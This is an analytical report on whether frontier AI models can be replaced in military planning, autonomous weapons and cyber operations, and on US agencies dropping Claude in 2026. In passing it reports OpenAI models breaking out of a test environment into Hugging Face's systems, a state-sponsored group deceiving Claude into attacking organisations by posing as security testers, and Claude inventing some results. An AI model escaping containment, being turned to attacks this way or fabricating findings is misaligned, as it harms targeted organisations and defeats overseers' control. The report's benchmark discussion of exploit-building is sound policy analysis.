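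In the same test, an Anthropic content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1 without explanation in nine of its 50 briefs, including every brief on one of the crises. On the other briefs, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5. A military that bought this ordinary commercial version would lose access to the model in some crises but not others, which is harder to plan around than a clear contractual ban. The military could negotiate a version without the filter or run an open-weight model, which no provider could interrupt.

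The other test found a larger gap on the law of war. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Where a legal limit applied, Claude Opus 4.6 made an unlawful recommendation in 8.0% of situations, compared with 17.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, the best open-weight model. The most common violation across the test was disproportionate force, followed by attacks on protected sites such as hospitals.

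A government that insists on lawful advice could therefore have been worse off switching from Claude to an open-weight model in early 2026. The evidence is weaker because three of the tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, also served as judges, although they followed checklists that military lawyers had written. The open-weight models tested are also several releases old.

GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more of the scenarios than Claude did and scored lower on the law, so a model that often declines military questions isn't necessarily a more lawful adviser. In an earlier test, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), three off-the-shelf models chose targets in simulated crises. All three selected some civilian targets, and the model used predicted the legal risk better than the region of the crisis did. Replacing one model with another of equal general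 ability may change how often the advice is unlawful.

### Weapons that guide themselves

Weapons that attack without a person approving each target have existed for years. Astral Codex Ten mentions missile defences on Navy ships, which don't use language models and operate where a person may be too slow to respond.

In the Windows on Theory essay, Barak calls a general-purpose frontier model "an extremely poor fit" for directing a weapon. Such a model runs in a data centre, so a drone would need a radio link to use it. The main attraction of an autonomous drone is that it keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, so it needs a model small enough to carry on board. Barak's employer, OpenAI, had just signed its own Pentagon contract and was arguing that cloud-only access would keep its models out of autonomous weapons.

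The guest writers on Astral Codex Ten disagree with OpenAI on that last point. They argue that an AI in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot does. That is correct wherever the link holds, for example against an enemy that can't jam it. For the reasons Barak gives, a military would usually prefer another design, but a cloud-controlled weapon is still possible.

Speed is a further problem for language models. Li and colleagues ran three small ones, of about 3 to 4 billion parameters, on a gaming laptop and found that they took 27 to 31 seconds on average to make a tactical decision. Compressing the models cut this to 17 to 20 seconds, but the share of lawful decisions fell from 31–39% to 8–15%. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 550 metres in 20 seconds. A small image-recognition model, by contrast, can process many frames a second because it only has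 to find an object in a picture.

The war in Ukraine supports Barak's view of the hardware. Jamming is intense there, and some small attack drones carry software that locks on to a target the operator has picked from the video feed, then steers the drone to it after the link fails. The software runs on a small onboard computer, and the militaries and drone makers that use it don't need a frontier company's model. Engineers have also found ways to avoid jamming without AI, such as controlling a drone through a long fibre-optic cable.

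This kind of guidance gives the drone only limited autonomy because a person still chooses the target. Keeping a lock on a chosen tank is much easier than deciding whether a man in a field is a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender. Ukraine's use of these drones therefore doesn't refute Amodei's argument that frontier systems are too unreliable to select and attack targets on their own.

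The planning tests support Amodei on reliability. Every model in MA-Bench averaged at least three of the listed mistakes per brief, and some of those mistakes were treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Even the most lawful model in WARBENCH gave unlawful advice in 8% of cases. These were written exercises, and a staff officer can correct a bad brief, but a weapon acting alone has no one to catch its mistakes.

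Barak and Amodei are mostly discussing different kinds of models. Amodei's objection concerns the large models that Anthropic sells, while a drone maker would use a small, specialised model whose reliability depends on its own training images and tests. A government may also accept a high error rate if the weapon is cheap and few civilians are nearby, and Anthropic's refusal does not prevent a government from making that choice.

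### What a refusal on autonomous weapons withholds

A frontier company that refuses to support autonomous weapons therefore withholds little of the technology that flies a drone. It could still withhold help with planning missions, coordinating groups of drones and writing their software.

The military could use other companies' models for planning, which did about as well as Claude in MA-Bench. People can also review a plan before launch, so a weaker model takes more of their time but doesn't lead to a launch based on an unchecked decision.

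In a drone swarm, ordinary control software keeps the drones spaced apart and prevents collisions, making adjustments many times a second. Turning an order such as "search these four villages" into a task for each drone, and revising the tasks when several drones are lost, is slower work. A language model at a ground station could do it before launch and whenever the link works. A frontier model may handle surprises better, but no public test measures this, and a military could fall back on fixed rules or a human controller.

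A frontier model would probably contribute most to software. It could write guidance code, build simulators, generate test cases and look for security flaws, though a refusal wouldn't affect finished code. CSIS thinks the government may already use Claude Code on Maven's own software, but neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed this. Michael has praised Claude for coding and said that OpenAI's Codex was "coming up strong".

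A frontier model could also speed up labelling training images, but people can label them without great expense. At 30 seconds an image, labelling the million pictures that Maven's team planned in 2017 would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly $420,000 at $50 an hour. Collecting pictures of the right vehicles, in the right weather and partly hidden under nets and trees, is likely to be harder than labelling them.

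It is also unclear how much of this work a ban on autonomous weapons covers. A program that keeps drones from colliding can serve a rescue mission or an attack, and a programmer can ask for it without mentioning weapons. Since Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, it would have had to rely on the Pentagon to apply the ban to such requests.

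## Cyber operations

Anthropic did not object to the military using Claude for cyber operations, but AI companies limit who may use their strongest models for this work. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and OpenAI runs a similar scheme. An agency that doesn't qualify has to find a substitute.

Cyber work is a contested task because an attacker can use a flaw in a program only until the owner fixes it. A model that finds only flaws the owner has already found is useless for attacking. Several AI scanners had checked curl, a widely used program for transferring data, before Mythos Preview searched it. Mythos found one minor flaw, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

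Most targets are easier to attack than curl. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that AI-run attacks have so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. An older model may be enough against such targets.

Cyber work consists of three quite different jobs. One is finding flaws, which are mistakes in a program that an outsider could abuse. Another is building exploits, or software that uses a flaw, for example to control the computer. The third is running an operation, which means moving from computer to computer across a network until the attacker reaches the goal, and this can take a skilled person days. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, whereas a spy agency needs all three skills.

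### The average lag

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared open-weight and closed models in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short tasks. Some suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

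GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In 2025, AISI measured lags of six to ten months.

Despite the shorter lag, open-weight models were still far behind the best closed ones. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 caught up with February's models just after the frontier had moved well past them. AISI cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

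Other estimates are similar. In October, Barry placed GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index, where it was the best open-weight model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months using 291 tasks. Lyptus measures models by how long the tasks they can complete take people, and that length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open-weight model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

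An agency may be able to make up part of that difference by letting a weaker model use more tokens. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. This helps only if the weaker model keeps improving with more tokens, and some don't.

### Who else could have found Mythos's flaws?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system. It highlighted a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, both free operating systems. It also gave selected organisations up to $100 million in credits to search their own software for flaws.

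In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort argued that much of this work didn't need Mythos. Fort founded AISLE, which uses AI to find and repair security flaws. He gave eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, the faulty piece of FreeBSD code and asked whether it was secure. All eight recognised the flaw, including a model with 3.6 billion active parameters that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, explained it fully, and another came close.

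Critics replied that AISLE had given the models the relevant code, so they did not have to search through an operating system's many thousands of files. The question about OpenBSD also pointed the models to the behaviour that caused the flaw. Semgrep, a company that sells code scanners, ran a test closer to Anthropic's. It gave models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files that contained the two flaws and asked them to look for problems. None found either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep told them which function to examine.

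After a reader found that one of AISLE's models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, AISLE ran six models three times each on that code. Three reported a flaw every time, two did so in some runs, and only GPT-OSS-120B never did. The score of eight out of eight on the original test shows little by itself, because a program that called every piece of code unsafe would have scored the same.

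Fort accepted that the test gave an upper limit on what the models could do alone, but replied that they don't have to work alone. A good scaffold splits a program into pieces, has cheap models read all of them, and filters out the false alarms. Anthropic's own method also ranked files before searching them. Fort compares cheap models to "a thousand adequate detectives" who can look everywhere. AISLE points to curl, where its system found six more flaws after Mythos had finished. That is good evidence for AISLE's system, but it doesn't show that small models are enough, because the company uses many kinds of models, including Anthropic's.

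### What HoF-Bench adds

AISLE's researchers, including Fort, followed up with a much larger test, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026). They asked ten cheap models to find 95 real flaws that AISLE's system had already found in eight open-source projects, including curl. Each model read one to seven files, typically about 900 lines in total, with no description of the flaw. A stronger model judged each report and gave credit only if it identified the same mistake, its cause and its effect.

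In four passes over the code, GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 of the 95 flaws, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash found 62, and the weakest model found 38. Repeating the search helped because a model often missed a flaw in one pass and caught it in the next. Mixing models also helped, as twelve passes shared among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, compared with $128 for GPT-5.6 Luna's four passes.

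HoF-Bench answers part of the criticism. It tests models on 95 flaws instead of the two showcased earlier, and gives them whole files without hints. But AISLE still told the models which files to read, and an AI system had already found all of the flaws. AISLE also tested no frontier model, so the results can't show how many more flaws one would have found.

The models did much worse on the kind of software that matters most to a spy agency. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, which is used for web pages, but only 31% of those in C, which most operating systems are written in. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in C. The models also produced between three and four reports for each listed flaw they found, and someone has to check every report.

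AISLE's product works with any company's models, so it benefits if customers think the scaffold matters more than the model. Anthropic benefits if customers think nothing can replace Mythos, which would also justify its decision to restrict access. Mozilla used Mythos to search Firefox, and its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the gains to both more capable models and much better techniques for steering them and filtering their output.

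Epoch AI, which sells neither product, found it unclear how much better Mythos is at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May 2026, but those organisations also had a lot of free credit to spend, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious, which saves time for the experts who check the reports.

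### Flaws in Windows

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) avoids the main problem with AISLE's tests. The researchers gave seven models 12 core Windows components, with no hint of where a flaw might be. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from the finished program. The researchers counted a flaw only if the model could make Windows crash and explain why, and they replayed every crash on fresh machines. An AI model, GPT-6 Sol, judged the explanations, and people corrected ten of its 334 verdicts.

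Three of the 12 components accounted for 75% of the findings, so the table also shows how many flaws each model found in the other nine.

| Model | Flaws found | In the other nine components | Cost per flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol (closed) | 116 | 17 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 56 | 17 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 (closed) | 25 | 6 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 19 | 8 | $11 |
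| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15 | 6 | $165 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 13 | 6 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna (closed, low-cost) | 4 | 2 | $23 |

GPT-6 Sol found six times as many flaws as the best open-weight model. The three open-weight models together found at most 47 different flaws, fewer than Claude Opus 5 alone. The gap narrowed to about two to one in the nine components that yielded fewer flaws, though these counts are low enough for chance to matter.

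The difference among closed models was just as large. An agency that lost access to GPT-6 Sol but could still buy Claude Opus 5 would have found about half as many flaws, at nearly five times the cost per flaw. Grok 4.7, from xAI, was barely ahead of DeepSeek, and the researchers estimated that the flaws DeepSeek found were more valuable.

Running DeepSeek for longer wouldn't have worked well in the Windows study, though its low price might tempt an agency to try. Each model could write up to three million tokens per component. DeepSeek found ten flaws in the first million, seven in the second and two in the third, while GPT-6 Sol found 43 in its last million. Kim and colleagues ran DeepSeek only once on each component, so they didn't test whether several fresh attempts would find more flaws.

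The weaker models often examined flawed code without identifying the flaw. GLM-5.3 examined 113 of the 154 functions in which some model found a flaw, but it reported only 13 flaws. A scaffold that points models at suspicious code would therefore not have closed the gap for GLM-5.3, though it might help with easier software.

### Turning a flaw into a working attack

The gap is clearer for exploits. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It scores how far the model gets with each, from causing a crash to taking full control. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the test in summer 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

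CAISI agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar overall to Opus 4.6's. A model four months behind the frontier can therefore score little more than a third as high as the best model when the frontier has just jumped. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, on a cyber index that mostly measures exploits. Epoch AI attributes some of the early doubts about Mythos to several testers having used a weaker, unfinished version.

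Later in July, CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same assessment, but did not gain full control with any of the 41 flaws. The most capable closed models gained full control with an average of 20. Partial progress raises the score but is useless to an attacker who needs control of the machine, so a score of 32% can wrongly make a model look more than halfway to the frontier.

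By the autumn, open-weight models could build some working exploits. When a developer publishes a repair, anyone can study it to find the flaw, and users who haven't installed it remain exposed. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox repairs and eight from 21 Windows repairs. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits for six Firefox releases before users received the repairs, at roughly $1,000 per release. Attackers therefore no longer need a closed model to target people who update late. The two papers used different tests, so their results don't show that GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview.

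In Z.ai's own ExploitBench tests, GLM-5.3 trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Z.ai chose which models to compare, and GLM-5.3 came last among the open-weight models in the Windows study, which suggests that one good benchmark result doesn't make it strong at hacking overall.

Almost all these figures are for closed models with their safeguards off. The commercial versions block many requests to build exploits, whereas GLM-5.2 never refused such a task in CAISI's tests. A government that buys the commercial version might therefore get less help than it would from a weaker open-weight model. To get the closed model's full advantage, it also needs the company's cooperation.

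### Running a long operation

AISI builds simulated company networks to test whole operations. One, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's July study, each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. On short tasks, the lag was four months. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025 that was behind the frontier in cyber skills even then.

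AISI gives this result less weight than the one for short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they lost track during a long job. The difference matters to an agency because a better scaffold or a human supervisor can help with the second problem.

A full attempt cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An agency could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Claude attempt, but the extra attempts don't help if they all stall early. DeepSeek is the cheaper choice for easier work. On short tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 a task and Opus cost $12.50.

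Kimi K3 got much further, reaching step 17 on average in the joint assessment, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole network in one of its ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 65% chance of at least one success. But staff on a real network may notice the failed attempts, whereas The Last Ones has no defenders and doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms.

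A test by the evaluation company Vals, which WIRED reported in November, found a smaller gap. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of the story, a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of its goals in two simulated networks and a DeepSeek model achieved 73%. The difference was larger in the harder network, where the model had to break into one company to reach another, with OpenAI's model achieving 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's 21. An attempt cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's.

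Closed models have since moved ahead again. AISI spent five months building a better-protected network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

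Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no human defenders, and AISI had to switch off one of Windows' security features. A network configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI used a simple setup and thinks that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

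AISI reported no open-weight results for Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, and that model beat GLM-5.3 even in Z.ai's own exploit tests, so this autumn's open-weight models would probably fail too. In December 2026, the best frontier models may nearly always succeed at breaking into a well-protected network without human help, and open-weight models may never succeed.

### What attackers and defenders would lose

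*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that a defender has to close every way in, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose AI can find 100 flaws in a program. The defender's model finds 60, which the defender repairs, and the attacker's weaker model finds 20 at random. On average, eight of the attacker's 20 will still be open. If a better model lets the defender find and repair 90, only two will be open on average, but the attacker will still have at least one about nine times in ten. In practice both models are likely to find the easiest flaws, which helps the defender.

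Without the better model, this defender has four times as many openings for attackers. An attacker limited to an open-weight model can still get into many ordinary targets, especially those that are slow to install security updates. Axios reports that hackers have already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

Defenders have some advantages that reduce their need for a frontier model. They usually have the source code of their own programs and can have cheap models read every file, so the objection that AISLE handed its models the relevant code matters less for them. They can also search openly and as often as they like. Woodward and Rogoyski note that many defenders already know of more flaws than they can repair. A model that finds more helps little until repairs speed up.

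Defenders also spend much of their day watching for intruders, which open-weight models do well. CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark, tests how well a model can read reports about attackers and write rules that detect them in a network's logs. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared 19 open-weight and seven closed models. When the models had enough turns to finish, the two best open-weight models matched or beat the two strongest closed ones, and one of the open-weight pair cost less than a tenth as much.

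In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The same article quotes the objection that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If that is right, many defenders are limited less by access to a good model than by how quickly they can act on its output.

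Attackers need frontier models most when their targets are well protected and promptly updated. Spy agencies are often most interested in such targets, which may be why the National Security Agency kept using Mythos after the Pentagon designated its maker a risk. If the agency has to wait six months for a substitute, its targets can find and fix their security flaws in the meantime.

A refusal may not stop such an agency, because its own hackers can take over where a model stalls. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Claude into attacking about 30 organisations by pretending to test their security. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people made a few key decisions and checked its results, which it sometimes invented. The group succeeded against only a few targets. AISI hasn't measured how much the newest models could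 help a human attacker, so nobody knows how far skilled staff can make up for a weaker model.

Governments without such staff are more exposed. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and allied governments lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that smaller countries should negotiate guaranteed access, hold open-weight models in reserve and keep investing in basic security, because lapses there still account for most successful break-ins.

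## What US agencies did when they had to give up Claude

President Trump's order of 27 February 2026 made agencies across the US government replace Claude at the same time. Their responses are better evidence of what they can do without than their officials' statements about what they need. Some switched within days, others stalled, and one apparently adopted a newer Anthropic model after the order.

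The ban was a fairly gentle test. The Pentagon had six months to phase Claude out and could keep using it in the meantime. No agency had to replace Claude in mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, because Anthropic had never allowed those uses. The test covered ordinary work, such as answering questions, writing code and analysing intelligence, and at one agency, hacking.

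### StateChat's step down

The State Department moved fastest. Its in-house chatbot, StateChat, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model. *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic*, a Reuters story carried by Free Malaysia Today in early March, quotes a memo saying, "For now, StateChat will use GPT4.1 from OpenAI." The Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency dropped Claude at the same time. State Department employees who had set up custom chatbots on Claude had until 6 March, a week after the order, to move them to another approved model, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*.

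The replacement was more than five months older than the model it replaced, and Epoch AI rates it much lower on its general index.

| Model | Released | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 (StateChat after the ban) | April 2025 | 138 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight, OpenAI) | August 2025 | 141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (StateChat before the ban) | September 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 154 |
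| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 157 |

StateChat lost nearly ten points, about as much as the frontier gains in eight months. An official who wants a letter tidied up would hardly notice the change, but one with a hard analytical problem might find the chatbot useless. If Sonnet 4.5 gets half the questions right on WeirdML, where scores rise gently with capability, and on ARC-AGI, where they rise steeply, Epoch AI's formula predicts about 32% and 12% for GPT-4.1. On a much easier task, with ARC-AGI's slope and a difficulty 30 points below Sonnet 4.5's level, Sonnet 4.5 would score 99.8% and GPT-4.1 would score 98.7%.

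GPT-4.1's training data was also older, ending in May 2024, while the Claude version's ended in June 2025, Nextgov/FCW reports. GPT-4.1 therefore has no information about who won the 2024 presidential election unless the user or a search tool supplies it. The older data doesn't affect summaries of cables that diplomats paste in, but a diplomat who asks for a foreign minister's name may get someone who has since left office.

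StateChat had not been using a frontier model before the ban either, since Sonnet 4.5 was already more than nine points behind the best model. State could in principle have switched to a better one, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Sonnet 4.5. The department probably chose the older GPT-4.1 because it had already approved and connected it. Even the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, scored slightly above GPT-4.1, though within the margin of error. State could therefore have run a chatbot about as good as the one it chose even if every company with closed models had refused to sell to it.

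State was following a presidential order, which partly explains how fast it switched. It might also have accepted losing Claude only because it expected the loss to be short. A court blocked the government-wide ban on 26 March, and by April agencies outside the Pentagon could work with Anthropic again, MeriTalk reported. But State could have shut StateChat down or asked for more time. Instead it kept the service running on a weaker model, which is good evidence that a model well below the frontier was good enough for its general office chatbot.

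### The Pentagon's slow start

Replacing Claude was harder for the Pentagon. In late February, people familiar with the dispute expected the Pentagon to take at least three months, and perhaps more than a year, to replace it on classified networks, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*. Operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the model, work out again how to share data with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude, and check that the replacement behaved as the military expected. A better model wouldn't make any of this work much faster.

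Claude was the only frontier model on those networks. A defence official said one key reason was that Anthropic's tools were the easiest to run on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's shared cloud contract. Google ran Gemini on its own cloud, and OpenAI worked mainly with Microsoft's.

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Later that month Reuters interviewed staff, former officials and contractors, most of them anonymously, for a story in Military Times. Many thought Claude was better than the alternatives. One IT contractor called it "the best" and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. An official said people had gone back to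 tools such as Microsoft Excel to query large datasets by hand.

The staff who returned to Excel may have done so only because they had no other approved model yet, so their return doesn't necessarily show that Claude was hard to replace. The other complaints were mostly about lost work. Developers had built agents to sift through data and would have to build them again. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the military's targeting and intelligence platform, contained prompts and workflows that people had written with Claude Code, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

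Some staff also delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle before the deadline. People who expect a ban to end have good reason not to spend months replacing a tool, even if the substitute is good.

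Some parts of the military could move off Claude much faster than others. On 17 March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools then in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Three days later, Colonel Arlon Smith told Janes that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in Maven. Much of the difference is probably because Stanley was talking about a war in progress, while the Marines were setting a policy for one service.

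### The exemption memo

A memo signed by Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, let units apply to keep using Claude beyond the six-month limit in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", where the work was mission-critical and "no viable alternative exists", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon*. Units had to submit a plan for limiting the risk and have senior leaders approve it.

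That condition nearly matches the definition of a binding refusal, so the number of approved exemptions would be the best single measure of how much the Pentagon needed Claude. The Pentagon confirmed that the memo existed but declined to comment further. Even a full count would need to be sorted by reason, because some exemptions might reflect paperwork problems rather than a need for Claude. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests", but one of the problems he described was that contractors would struggle to certify that no Anthropic code remained anywhere in their supply chains.

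The memo prioritized removing Claude from systems for nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. A military would be especially reluctant to accept worse performance in these systems, so the Pentagon either thought it could manage without Claude there or worried more about Anthropic than about losing the model.

### Michael's account and the BBC's

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". By this account, Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either.

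The Pentagon then set 30 September as the deadline for ending all its Anthropic-related activities, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC's report, published on MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also quotes people who said Claude was still in use the week before for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and military operations against Iran. Several described Claude as part of Maven.

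If Claude was still running in Maven in late September, Michael was wrong about the most important system. But his account and the BBC's conflict less than they seem to. The BBC's sources said Claude had been used the previous week but did not say it was in Maven, and they gave no date when they described Claude in Maven. Michael had also conceded that a tenth of the classified work still ran on Claude. Palantir may also have switched Maven's standard model while some units kept running older workflows.

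On 8 June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across classified systems. This is only a rough guide to when Maven switched, because some tests may have continued afterwards. A switch between spring and July would fit both that report and Michael's "months ago".

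Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. Michael has been the Pentagon's most visible critic of Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi 2026) reports that he reaffirmed the blacklist in early September despite remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, when the administration was visibly divided over the company. An easy migration would vindicate his position. The contractors and former officials who spoke to the BBC and Reuters may have built their work on Claude, and those who have left the department may be describing an earlier stage. Anonymity protects them from punishment but makes it impossible to check what they saw firsthand.

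Michael's description of the dispute is also a reason for caution, because the restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits that both courts described. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbade "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In an order on the wider ban, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

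The most reliable statements are those that hurt the speaker's case. The exemption memo says that some uses might have no alternative, and Michael admitted that the work was unfinished after six months. On the other side, the BBC's sources accepted that some military departments had adopted OpenAI's tools more widely. Together, these statements suggest that the Pentagon replaced Claude in most of its classified work in about half a year, and that the last part took longer than it had planned.

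The claim that users prefer ChatGPT is weaker. Michael gave no figures, and soldiers were probably comparing a recent ChatGPT with a Claude several months older, because the Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of Claude after deciding to remove it. Frontier models usually gain about seven points on Epoch AI's index in half a year, so soldiers might have liked a newer Claude just as much.

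The Pentagon may also still be using some Anthropic products. Asked on CNBC about current use of Claude, Michael said "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", a narrower statement than October's. Contractors have to remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq. The appeals court's September ruling lets the department keep issuing these orders unless a rehearing overturns it.

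### Twenty minutes at home, four hours at work

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI service, shows how much a model's surroundings matter. In February a defence official expected more frontier models to be widely available there before summer, but ChatGPT and Grok arrived only around the end of August. Vincent interviewed several officials with access, all anonymous. One was enthusiastic and refused to look at any product that staff had not run through AI at least once.

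Another official paid for Claude privately and estimated that 20 minutes with it at home achieved as much as four hours on the government's computers. The official attributed the difference to GenAI.mil's lack of an API, the connection through which other software can send requests to a model, rather than to the model's capability. Without an API, staff couldn't build agents or give the AI access to their email.

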